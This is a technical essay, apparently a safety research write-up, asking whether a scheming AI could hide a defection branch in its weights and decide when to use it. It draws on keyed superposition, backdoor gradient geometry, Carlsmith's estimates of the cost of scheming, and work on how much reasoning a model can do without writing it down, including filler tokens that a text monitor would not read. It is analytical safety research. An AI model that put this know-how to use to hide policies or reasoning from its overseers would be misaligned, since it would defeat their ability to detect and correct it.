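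This comparison explains why storing extra models reduced performance so little. The keys divide the network's capacity among the models, and a tenth of ResNet-50 is nearly enough for classifying small photographs. Adding a second full model hurts the first about as much as removing half its weights would. The loss may be tiny or large, depending on how much spare capacity the first model had. A defection branch would presumably need far less than half the network. If the same rule holds for smaller shares, a branch that takes up 1 per cent of the network hurts the main policy as much as shrinking it by 1 per cent would.

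### Storing deltas from a common base

Zhou and colleagues stored models that other researchers had already fine-tuned, and did no training during or after storage, so the weights could not adapt to the noise. They applied keys only to the deltas. Besides flipping signs, they moved each delta's layers to new positions among layers of the same type, and moved them back on retrieval.

They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on image classification, and two language models, Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on short tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the table, "plain addition" means adding the deltas to the base without keys, and all figures are averages over the tasks.

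| Models stored | Base model | Plain addition | With keys | Kept separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 smaller CLIP models | 48.2% | 69.8% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| 8 larger CLIP models | 64.5% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| 14 larger CLIP models | 68.1% | 79.1% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| 20 larger CLIP models | 65.2% | 73.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| 8 Flan-T5 models | 75.7% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 7 GPT-2 models | 44.5% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 82.0% |

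For the smaller CLIP models, plain addition kept about half of the gain from fine-tuning, and using keys kept 99 per cent. The gap averaged 0.4 points but varied by task. Accuracy did not fall on satellite images, while on makes of car it fell from 78.3 to 76.7 per cent, which is outside the near-lossless range. With Flan-T5 the averages were equal, and no task lost more than 0.6 points.

For the larger CLIP models, the gap rose from 0.1 points with eight models to 0.7 with twenty. The formula predicts more noise as more models are stored, but the set of tasks also changed between the two results. Without keys, the gap with twenty models was about twenty points.

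The keys worked for the reasons expected from the algebra. Zhou and colleagues got poor results with keys that change lengths. Accuracy also fell when they applied keys only to every third or fourth layer, though applying them to every second layer made little difference. With keys, the best value of the scaling factor $\lambda$ was higher, so retrieved models could keep more of their own delta.

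GPT-2 clearly fails by the same standard. Its average fell by 5.4 points, and most of the improvement over plain addition came from moving the layers. Sign keys alone reached only 71.3 per cent. On one paraphrase test, the separate model scored 80.4 per cent, plain addition 69.6 and sign keys alone 46.1, so the keys did considerably worse than plain addition on that task. On another test, which involves identifying duplicate questions, the full method came within 0.3 points of the separate model.

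Zhou and colleagues do not explain this difference, but they acknowledge that their method depends on properties of fine-tuned weights that researchers have yet to identify. The GPT-2 models were fine-tuned with a step size five times that used for the smaller CLIP models, which may have made the deltas, and hence the noise, larger relative to the base model. Seven deltas were enough to seriously damage GPT-2, the only network tested of the type that now dominates language modelling, which reads a text from left to right and predicts each next word.

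The method also needs a fixed amount of extra storage. The base model has to stay outside the keyed sum, because undoing a key on the combined total would scramble the base model, so storage for Flan-T5 doubles. After that, further models take up almost no more space, and twenty larger CLIP models fit into about a ninth of the space they would need separately. But a base model and a single delta take up as much space as two whole models, so the method saves nothing for one extra policy.

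### Pretrained weights in place of a key

A separate key may be unnecessary if the networks differ enough. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, took seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. They adapted each one to a task with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small delta to add to them. Then they summed the seven deltas and added that sum to every model.

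Over eight image tasks, the models averaged 90.06 per cent with the shared total, 90.34 per cent with their own deltas and 59.85 per cent without any delta. When Watanabe and colleagues left a model's own delta out of the total, its average was 59.91 per cent. The other six deltas therefore had almost no effect on it, and each model in effect used only its own delta from the total.

The deltas of different models were nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 0.0013. Two deltas trained on the same model for the same task, but from different random starting points, had a cosine of 0.42. Watanabe and colleagues caution that orthogonality alone does not explain the result, and that weak effects might add up with many more models.

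A hidden policy could not easily rely on this kind of separation. The difference between pretrained weights seems to keep the deltas apart, but a hidden policy would share the main policy's network and pretrained weights. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where all the deltas came from one base, plain addition caused heavy losses. The selector is also large, because it is an entire pretrained model.

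### Larger language models

*SuperFormer* (Zeman, Pucer and colleagues, 2023) extended keyed storage to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and applied it to a sequence of text-classification tasks. Nobody seems to have published a test of keyed sums on language models with billions of weights. The version of GPT-2 that Zhou and colleagues used has about 124 million weights.

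Work on compressing deltas comes closest to storing models under keys. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) shrinks each delta to a sixteenth of its size and stores it separately, without keys. The tests included two chat models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion. Their average over eight scores fell from 68.7 to 66.8. All four scores for truthfulness and safety rose slightly, but one model's coding score dropped from 73.2 to 59.8. Compression errors differ from retrieval noise, but both leave the model with an approximate delta, and a small drop in the average can hide a much larger drop in one skill.

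Compression also shows how well a keyed sum does as a way of saving space. *D-QRELO* (2026), another method for compressing language-model deltas, gives the total storage as

$$(1 + \rho K)\,\mathcal{M},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the size of the base model, $K$ the number of deltas and $\rho$ the fraction to which each one shrinks. At a sixteenth, one delta brings the total to $1.06\,\mathcal{M}$. A base model with a keyed sum beside it takes $2\mathcal{M}$ however many deltas the sum contains, so keys save space only with more than sixteen. A LoRA delta is smaller still. The eight LoRA versions of Flan-T5 that Zhou and colleagues tested added only 5 per cent to the storage when kept separately, which left the keys little to save. If a hidden policy differs only slightly from the main one, the small size of that difference does far more to make it cheap than any system of keys.

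### Accuracy and loss

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which is how often the model's top answer is right. Noise can greatly lower the probability a model gives the correct answer without changing its top answer. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 95 per cent, and noise reduces this to 60 per cent. The top answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change. But the usual loss function is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss on that example rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51.

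When accuracy is high, a small difference in accuracy can also mean a large relative difference in the number of mistakes. In Guo and colleagues' group-normalised network, storing four tasks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 percentage points. This raised the error rate from 6.7 to 10 per cent, or about 50 per cent more mistakes. Even the near-lossless version with batch normalisation made about 11 per cent more mistakes than a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

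Whether training pushes against a stored policy depends on how the policy affects the loss, not accuracy. A second model that leaves accuracy unchanged may still raise the loss, and training might then erase it or move it to where it interferes less.

Language models probably have less spare capacity than the image classifiers in these experiments. In pretraining, a language model has to assign a probability to every possible next word in text on every subject, and its loss keeps falling as developers add weights. If language models stored in one network divide its capacity as the models in ResNet-50 did, storing a second complete model would raise the loss about as much as halving the number of weights, which developers would notice. They might well not notice a policy that needed only a thousandth of the weights. But these experiments stored classifiers and fine-tuned models with tasks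 of their own, and none measured how much a policy that small would reduce performance.

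## Theory of a network that must choose and run the hidden policy itself

A scheming network has no operator to supply a key, so while it writes code or answers questions, it must also keep checking whether to defect. Storage experiments don't measure the resources needed to make that choice or to run the check alongside other work.

### Choosing a key without outside help

Cheung and colleagues came closest to the problem of choice in a run on slowly rotating images that used a thousand keys instead of ten. They drew a new random key at every step of the first full turn, then reused the same thousand keys on the next. The only task information they needed was when the cycle restarted.

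This network did worse than the one with ten keys but better than one with none. It may have done worse than the ten-key network for reasons other than poorer information about the task. A thousand models now shared the training data that ten had shared before, and the same weights had to hold a hundred times as many models. Mixing each key with those of neighbouring steps recovered some of the lost accuracy. In all these runs, a step counter picked the key regardless of the image. Cheung and colleagues suggested that later work on automatic selection could let gradient descent adjust the keys.

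Once a network has a signal for which policy applies, acting on the signal is fairly simple. Let $g$ be 1 if the hidden policy should run and 0 if it should not, and let $x$ be an entry of the input between $-1$ and 1. Write ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single neuron can then multiply $x$ by $g$:

$$g x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2g - 1) - g.$$

If $g$ is 1, the neuron produces $x + 1$, and subtracting $g$ leaves $x$. If $g$ is 0, the neuron receives $x - 1$, which is never positive, so the result is zero. Subtracting $2gx$ from $x$ flips the sign of $x$ exactly when $g$ is 1.

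A network can therefore switch between two sign keys by using one extra neuron for each sign on which they differ. Two random keys differ on about half their signs, so a layer with 2,048 inputs would need about 1,024 extra neurons in front of it, as would every other keyed layer of that width, though a design that needs fewer might exist. A narrow circuit with a handful of inputs would need only a handful of extra neurons. In either case, the network must still compute the correct value of $g$.

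### Inferring the task from the network's own outputs

Wortsman and colleagues showed that a network's outputs can be used to identify which of its stored models fits the input. Each stored model was a mask that switched off some of the connections in a network of fixed random weights. In some tests, they did not specify the task, and a procedure used the outputs to choose the mask.

The procedure relies on confidence. A classifier gives each class a probability $p_c$, and the entropy of its output,

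$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

is low when one class gets almost all the probability and high when many classes share it. A mask should give confident answers on the kind of image it learned from, and uncertain ones elsewhere. Trying all $k$ masks in turn would take $k$ runs of the network. Wortsman and colleagues instead run it once with a blend of all the masks, each with a weight $\alpha_i = 1/k$. They then calculate how the entropy would change with a small increase in each weight, and choose the mask for which

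$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

is largest. This takes one run forwards through the network and one backwards to get the gradient, however many masks there are.

The method was tested on digits with shuffled pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The comparison was keyed superposition with rotation keys, with the right key supplied each time.

| Tasks learned | Masks, task inferred from one image | Keys, correct key supplied | Separate networks |
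|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 96.0% | 87.8% | 96.7% |
| 250 | 95.7% | 61.1% | 96.6% |

The gap between masks and keys mostly reflects interference, which masks avoid. The comparison with separate networks is more useful for the problem of choice. Wortsman and colleagues scored an image as wrong whenever the procedure chose the wrong task, and accuracy with masks was still within about a percentage point of that of separate networks. A smaller network reached 93.5 per cent over 2,500 tasks, compared with 94.7 per cent for separate networks.

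Shuffled digits make the choice easy, because any two tasks look completely different. Wortsman and colleagues also tested 36 tasks that differed only by rotations of ten degrees. They used 128 images at a time and a slower procedure that eliminates half the candidates at each step. This method scored 96.1 per cent, against 98.0 for separate networks. They also tried to infer the task in a network with shared weights trained on the first task and a small set of scaling factors for each later one. After 250 tasks, that network scored 92.0 per cent when the task was inferred from 128 images and 55.7 per cent when it was inferred from one.

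Even on shuffled digits, the entropy method needed spare outputs. Classifying the digits takes only ten outputs, but cutting the output layer from 200 to 25 reduced accuracy after 250 tasks from 95.7 to 57.0 per cent. A different measure of confidence, designed around the spare outputs, kept accuracy at 88.2 per cent with 25 outputs. Wortsman and colleagues report that task inference also fails on harder and less uniform problems, where a mask may give confident answers to images from another task.

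Much of this system, including the masks and the selection procedure written by programmers, sits outside the shared weights. The procedure uses gradients of the entropy of the network's output, which an ordinary network does not compute when in use. One variation stores the masks in a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that settles into stored patterns, but this second network is about as large as the first. In a test with only five tasks, recovering a mask took about thirty gradient steps.

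Confidence would also be a poor guide for a schemer choosing between policies. It distinguishes masks because each was trained on a different kind of image, but a schemer's honest and dishonest policies would draw on the same knowledge and apply to the same requests. Both could produce a piece of code with equal confidence. The schemer's choice depends on whether defection would succeed, and the entropy of the output is little evidence of that.

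### How many circuits can share a network

A network that runs several circuits at once has less room than one that only stores information. The theory usually starts with features, properties of an input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Adler and Shavit prove that computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters, for a broad class of tasks that includes logical operations on pairs of features. Representing the features can take as few as $\log m$ neurons. Leaving out constant factors, a million features would take about 3,700 neurons to compute and 14 to represent.

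*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a single layer that computes whether both features in each of many pairs are present, using fewer neurons than there are pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the width such designs need depends on how the inputs are encoded, how few features are present at once and whether later layers must compute with the results. A policy would need later layers to do this, so the relevant theory concerns whole circuits, from the first layer to the last.

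Suppose a large network has $D$ neurons in each layer and has to hold $T$ small circuits. Each circuit is a network with the same number of layers but only $d$ neurons in each. If $Td$ is larger than $D$, the circuits cannot all have neurons of their own. They can still share neurons if each input needs only a few circuits. Let $z$ be the number of circuits in use on a given input, and suppose every neuron of an unused circuit has activation zero.

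To let the circuits share, a designer copies each small neuron into several large ones and reads it back by averaging the copies. Two circuits may overlap in only one of these copies, so neither can badly distort the other's average. Each weight matrix of the large network, from the second layer on, is a sum over all the circuits:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t,$$

where $U_t$ reads circuit $t$'s values from the large layer, $w_t$ holds the circuit's own weights, and $E_t$ writes the results into the next layer. $U_t$ and $E_t$ do much the same work as keys, but the network applies all of them to every input, so nobody has to pick one. A circuit runs if its input is present and stays at zero if not.

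The first layer adds little interference. Signals from active circuits leak into the neurons they share with inactive circuits, but the leak is only about $\sqrt{zd/D}$ relative to a signal of size 1, or 0.14 for $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 100$ and $z = 2$. It does not depend on the number of stored circuits, because inactive circuits carry no signal.

From the second layer on, the unused circuits add noise. They carry no signal of their own, but their weights are still part of $W$ and multiply whatever reaches them, including the leak from the active circuits. Some of the result goes to neurons that the active circuits are using. Each contribution is tiny, but thousands of stored circuits produce a great many of them.

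If nothing stopped this process, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer. With 2,500 circuits in the example, that means fivefold growth per layer, and the noise would soon drown the signal. An earlier version of the theory got this calculation wrong and allowed too much noise to build up over several layers. The corrected version requires every unused circuit to ignore small inputs. ReLU makes this possible, because a neuron with a suitable negative offset outputs exactly zero until its input passes a threshold. Noise can then get through only where an active circuit is holding neurons open, and the typical error in layer $l$ is about

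$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}} \qquad \text{for } l \geq 2.$$

This is an average, and some circuits will be unluckier than others. Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input adds another factor of $z \log T$ under the square root. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of circuits can be at most about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}.$$

The ratio $D^2/d^2$ is the number of weights in a layer of the large network divided by the number in a layer of one circuit. So even with one circuit active at a time, the circuits cannot have more weights in total than the network that holds them. This makes sense, since each weight can store only a limited amount of information.

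In the example, the bound gives $10^8 / (4 \times 10^4) = 2{,}500$ circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. But the scheme breaks down at 2,500, where the formula for typical error already gives 0.71 in the second layer, against a signal of 1. Putting the factor of $\log T$ back into the bound reduces the number to about 400.

Running a circuit adds far more error than storing one. A defection branch that never runs adds one to $T$, which raises the typical error by 0.02 per cent when 2,500 circuits are already in place. A circuit that checks every input for an opportunity to defect adds one to both $T$ and $z$. Going from two active circuits to three raises the error by 22 per cent and cuts the bound from 2,500 circuits to about 1,100. The increase is smaller in a network that already runs many circuits at once. Going from 20 to 21 raises the error by only 2.5 per cent, though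 this is still far more than the stored branch adds.

These results apply only to narrow circuits. If a hidden policy needed 5,000 of the 10,000 neurons in each layer, the bound for two active circuits would be one circuit in total. The theory also assumes that $z$ is much smaller than $D/d$, but in this case $D/d$ is only 2. So the theory doesn't show that a network could run a complete second model beside the first. Cheung and colleagues did fit fifty full-width models into one network, but those models used only a few of the directions available in each layer, and only one ran at a time.

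### A hand-built test

Researchers have tested the construction in a network whose weights they set by hand. Each small circuit in the network stored a vector of two numbers and rotated it by a fixed angle at every layer if an on/off signal was on. Each layer had 1,000 neurons, and each circuit used four of them, two for the vector and two for the signal.

The signal needs two neurons because one would let errors grow. If the network passed the signal $\alpha$ on as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$, any error in a signal of 1 would double at each layer. Two neurons can compute a step instead:

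$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5).$$

This is exactly 0 when $\alpha$ is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when it is above 0.75, so small errors disappear. The drawback is that half of each circuit only preserves a single yes or no. A design for this task alone could have computed the signals once and copied them forward, but the aim was to test a method for circuits in general, where the answer may change from layer to layer.

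The network held 557 circuits, a little over twice the 250 that would have fitted side by side. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With two active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first three rotations, but all 557 did so for only the first. With three active, the average circuit still did better than guessing for the first three, but at least one circuit failed at the first.

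The failures came from unused circuits switching on. Once the noise in an off signal passed 0.25, it got through the step and activated neurons that should have been silent, which produced more noise. The builders called this a seizure. Their formulas predicted the errors well while they were small but underestimated them once a seizure began.

For a single active circuit, the bound of $D^2/d^2$ would allow 62,500 circuits of this size, over a hundred times the number that this network already had difficulty running. The bound describes how capacity grows in very wide networks and leaves out constant factors that matter a lot at 1,000 neurons. One of the builders estimated that the construction works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. For this network that is 250 circuits, which would have fitted without sharing neurons. In the earlier example, the same figure gives 40 circuits, where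 100 would fit side by side. On that rough extrapolation, sharing neurons fits more circuits only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Better error correction might lower this threshold.

The test also didn't require the network to choose which circuits to run. The builders set the on/off signals in the input, so each signal was correct at the start and the network only had to preserve it.

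### The cost of reasoning about when to defect

A gate takes a few neurons, but most of the computation scheming adds at run time goes into deciding when to open it. Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning: deciding to do well in training, checking whether an opportunity is real, and getting away with any early undermining. He made a rough estimate for the first.

He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that carries out fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If reaching the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model does nothing useful for its score until it has finished, then the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. He compared this with the parameters a schemer might save by having a goal that is simpler to store. He assumed that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler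 goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of them. He thought it would be strange for so small a saving to outweigh the loss of 0.1 per cent of the computation.

The two percentages differ by a factor of a thousand, but one is a share of computation and the other is a share of parameters. Comparing them works only if losing one per cent of either reduces a model's performance by about the same amount. Carlsmith called the calculation "very initial and hazy" and asked for a more rigorous version. He also noted that a model might do some of the reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store its conclusion instead of working it out again for every input.

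Ten reasoning steps out of 10,000 take up 0.1 per cent of the computation only if the rest of the network is idle during those steps. If the reasoning uses 100 neurons in layers of 10,000 and the other neurons keep working on the task, the share falls to 0.001 per cent. That is still ten times the saving in parameters, but both figures are too small to support a strong conclusion.

Checking for opportunities could take much more reasoning than deciding to do well in training, and Carlsmith leaves it out of his estimate. People who worry most about scheming tend to expect all three kinds of reasoning to take little effort, a view he calls "scheming is easy". On this view, a capable model would quickly see the point of playing along, would easily tell a real opportunity from a trap and would face supervisors too weak to notice sabotage. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to play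 along, less so for checking for opportunities and least of all for sabotage, at least in models only somewhat better than humans. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police set traps and control much of what the plotter can learn.

How much capacity a schemer needs for checking thus depends on its overseers. Carlsmith observes that a professional poker player needs little effort to deceive an amateur, and the same might be true of a model far more capable than its overseers. Against good overseers, a schemer that checks too little will fall for their traps, but too much checking leaves less capacity for its task and may lower its score.

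A schemer could save effort by waiting for a sign that is easy to recognize and that nobody could fake. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. A model that defected only on seeing the factors would be very hard to trap. But Carlsmith points out that no such sign may appear before the model has helped its developers a good deal with preventing AI takeovers. A schemer that relies on such a simple check may therefore wait too long.

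Whether these burdens affect which model training produces depends on how much slack training leaves. Carlsmith thinks larger influences, such as how much reasoning a model can write out, could easily swamp both the burden of extra reasoning and the benefit of a simpler goal. If so, a schemer's extra computation gives little protection against scheming, and the even smaller burden of storing a dormant branch does little to make scheming more likely.

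### Models that reason in text

Carlsmith's 2023 estimate treats each input as a single pass through the network. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token, or piece of a word, takes another pass. In a Transformer, later passes can look up intermediate results from earlier ones, so a model needs to reach a short conclusion only once. On Carlsmith's figures, ten steps of reasoning would then make up 0.1 per cent of one pass but only 0.00001 per cent of a 10,000-token answer.

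Long reasoning is harder to hide. A result from one layer of an earlier pass can only feed into higher layers of a later one, so attending to earlier passes does not let a model chain together more steps than its layers allow. To chain more, it has to write something into the text and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through interpretable steps, such as written reasoning. The paper calculates upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

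Ten steps would fit easily within a single pass, so the model could decide to do well in training without writing the decision down, but a careful check for traps might not fit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used easy mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing. When it had to answer at once, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved half of the problems that would take a skilled student about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months. The figures are approximate because the model itself estimated the human times.

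Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a later and broader set of tests, found that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning doubles about every year. Models that can write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast on software tasks. Redwood Research attributes the difference to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the gains in capability since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Even at the slow end of its estimates, models would be able to do almost ten minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning by 2030. Mathematics may be a poor stand-in for judging whether an opportunity is real, but if that judgement would take a person an hour, models at that level could not make it without writing something down.

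Text can also help a model without showing its reasoning. In tests on questions that require several facts in succession, Redwood Research had models count from 1 to 300 before answering. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46 to 60 per cent on questions with two steps, and from 18 to 34 per cent on questions with three. The numbers give the model more passes in which to work on the question, but a monitor who reads only the text would see only counting.

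So a schemer that reasons in text is constrained less by computation than by the risk that someone reads its reasoning. A thirty-token note about whether to defect would make up only 0.3 per cent of a 10,000-token answer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an informal post that returns to Carlsmith's argument about speed, objects to counting only the evidence that points towards more danger, but it acknowledges that models have come up with scheming as a strategy when their circumstances pushed them towards it.

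How much protection readable text offers also depends on how developers build their models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats a step as readable if it began as ordinary human language and developers have not since changed what kind of data it carries. By this measure, hidden depth would probably grow slowly as developers enlarge standard Transformers. It could grow a lot in designs that reason in internal vectors instead of words, and such a model could check for traps at length without writing anything down.

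## Experiments on what gradient descent finds without being given keys

Nobody would give a schemer keys, so any separation between its honest conduct and its defection branch would have to come from training. Researchers have looked for this kind of separation in networks trained in the ordinary way. Many of these networks contained a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might label photographs correctly unless there is a small yellow square in one corner, in which case it labels them "cat" whatever they show.

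A network with a backdoor holds two behaviours in one set of weights and switches between them without an operator. In this respect it is more like a schemer than Cheung and colleagues' network is. Some measurements suggest that the two behaviours barely affect each other in training, but removing one backdoor from a language model often removes others.

### When training one behaviour leaves another alone

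Suppose that behaviours $a$ and $b$ share a network, and that their losses have gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$. A small step of gradient descent on $a$ changes the loss of $b$ by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \lVert g_a \rVert \lVert g_b \rVert \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90 degrees, the step leaves $b$ alone. At a smaller angle, training on $a$ also improves $b$, and at a larger one it does damage.

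In a single layer $y = Wx$, it is easy to see where the angle comes from. The gradient for one example is $\delta x^{T}$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ lists how much the loss would change with each output. For an example of each behaviour,

$$g_a \cdot g_b = (\delta_a \cdot \delta_b)\,(x_a \cdot x_b).$$

Keyed superposition makes the second factor small by scrambling each input with its own key before it reaches the shared weights. Even if two inputs are identical, scrambling them with two random sign keys of 2,048 entries leaves a cosine of only about 0.02 between them, or an angle of about 89 degrees. An ordinary network doesn't scramble its inputs, so its gradients for the two behaviours will be orthogonal only if the inputs already differ enough or training makes the activations or errors differ.

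Orthogonal gradients are not enough to determine how the network stores the behaviours. Two behaviours in separate neurons have orthogonal gradients, and so do two models spread over the same weights under random keys.

### Angles between backdoor and clean gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured these angles in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, they averaged the gradient over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 images with the trigger, then calculated the angle between the two averages. The table shows some of their results after 10 and 100 passes through the training data, with the cosine of the angle after 100 passes.

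| Trigger | Angle after 10 passes | Angle after 100 passes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 72° | 79° | 0.19 |
| Pattern blended over the image | 61° | 73° | 0.30 |
| Slight warping | 62° | 65° | 0.42 |
| Reflection | 55° | 61° | 0.48 |
| Combination of ordinary image features | 40° | 43° | 0.73 |
| No backdoor | 31° | 42° | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in counting an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network. Eight of the 13 backdoors for which they list angles met that standard by the end of training. But the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so a step on clean images still changes the backdoor's loss by a third as much as an equally long step along the backdoor's own gradient. For the small patch, the fraction is a fifth. With random sign keys on 2,048 inputs, it would be about a fiftieth.

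All the angles are below 90 degrees, so steps on clean images tended to help the backdoor a little. The two behaviours seem to have shared some useful machinery instead of competing for it. This supports the idea that a network can add a second behaviour with little extra capacity, though for a different reason than independent storage.

The angles mostly grew during training, but some of that growth probably has nothing to do with backdoors. In the network with no backdoor, the angle, presumably between two batches of ordinary images, grew by 11 degrees, more than the angle for the patch did. The growth therefore may not mean that gradient descent was gradually separating the behaviours.

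The angle depended heavily on the kind of trigger. With the patch, it stayed between 78 and 80 degrees whether 1, 10 or 50 per cent of the training images had the trigger. It fell to between 47 and 50 degrees when the patch worked only on images of one class, so that the network had to recognise both the patch and the object. The trigger made of ordinary image features gave the lowest angle. A schemer's cue for defecting would presumably be a combination of ordinary facts about its situation, such as what access it has and who is watching. If the pattern holds outside image classification, the schemer's defection branch would be much less separate than a backdoor triggered by a patch.

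Less separation did not always mean a greater loss on the main task. A clean network scored 93.8 per cent on ordinary images. The network with the patch scored 93.5 and the one with the trigger made of ordinary features scored 92.5, which fits the expected pattern. But the largest loss, to 90.5 per cent, came from a backdoor whose trigger varied with the image, even though its gradients were 71 degrees apart, which is close to orthogonal by this standard.

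Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem about what orthogonality would achieve. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights after it has gone on to learn the clean task. For an input $x_b$ with the trigger, a linear approximation gives the later output as

$$f(x_b; \theta_c) \approx f(x_b; \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b; \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

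If the gradient is orthogonal to the change in the weights, the last term is zero and the backdoor works exactly as before. The theorem assumes this orthogonality, and the measured angles only roughly support it. Those angles are between batch averages at one moment, while the theorem requires the gradient for every triggered input to be orthogonal to the whole later change in the weights. So the theorem doesn't explain why gradient descent would separate the two behaviours.

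### A trigger that works like a key

The way people choose triggers may explain much of the separation. Later theory often assumes orthogonality. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites it as a key characteristic of backdoors, and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a version of it.

Flynn and colleagues study a linear classifier, which decides between two classes by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The average inputs of the classes are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the trigger adds a vector $\alpha v$, where $v$ has length one and $\alpha$ sets its strength. They assume that

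$$v^{T} C^{k} \mu \to 0 \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

as the number of dimensions grows, where $C$ describes how the entries of the data vary together. With $k = 0$, this means that the trigger is orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes the classes. The other values of $k$ rule out an indirect link through correlations in the data.

Flynn and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that random vectors are nearly orthogonal, which keyed superposition also relies on, and that a typical trigger has no particular connection with the classes. In a linear classifier, the gradient on each example is a multiple of the example itself, so what the classifier learns about $v$ hardly affects what it learns about $\mu$. The trigger serves as a key that a person chose before training began.

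In the same theory, a more distinctive trigger does less harm to the main task. An image with a weak trigger still looks like its true class, so learning to mislabel it makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. When the trigger in the training images is stronger, the classifier can identify the images that carry it by the trigger alone, and its accuracy on clean images goes up. Flynn and colleagues proved this for the simplest loss function and found the same pattern in ResNet-18.

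An obvious cue also helps to explain why image classifiers learned backdoors so quickly in an early experiment. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained classifiers with nine kinds of backdoor, each time placing triggers in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The loss on images with triggers always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the nine backdoors it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They explained that the trigger gives the network one simple rule to learn, while ordinary photographs include many hard cases.

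The speed shows that gradient descent readily finds a second behaviour when the examples reward it and a simple cue marks them. It does not show that the behaviour is separate, since a network could also learn quickly by reusing features it already has. A network would learn a hidden policy with a complicated cue more slowly. Two of the nine backdoors tied the trigger to the network's internal features instead of a fixed pattern of pixels, and those two took longer to learn.

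### Two rules for two contexts

A fairer test of whether networks learn to separate tasks on their own would use two ordinary tasks, as *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) does. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a later review from the same group, describes the task as deciding whether to plant a tree in one of two gardens. Trees vary in how leafy and how branchy they are. Only leafiness matters in one garden and only branchiness in the other, so a tree may suit only one of the gardens.

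The networks learned in one of two ways, depending on the size of their initial weights. With large initial weights, learning was "lazy", meaning the hidden layer stayed close to a random expansion of its inputs, with enough dimensions for the output layer to learn both rules from it. With small initial weights, learning was "rich", meaning the hidden layer itself changed. It suppressed leafiness in the garden where only branchiness counted and branchiness in the other, and it represented the two tasks in low-dimensional, orthogonal spaces.

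This result is the best evidence that gradient descent can produce something like keys without being given them. When the activations $x_a$ and $x_b$ for two tasks are orthogonal, $x_a \cdot x_b$ is zero, so updating the next layer's weights on one task doesn't change its output on the other. But lazy networks learned the rules without orthogonal activations, so a network doesn't need them to hold two behaviours.

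Training on the gardens also pushed the networks to keep the rules apart, because the same tree could require opposite answers. By contrast, a schemer's honest and dishonest policies produce the same outputs on every training input, so confusing them would not raise the loss.

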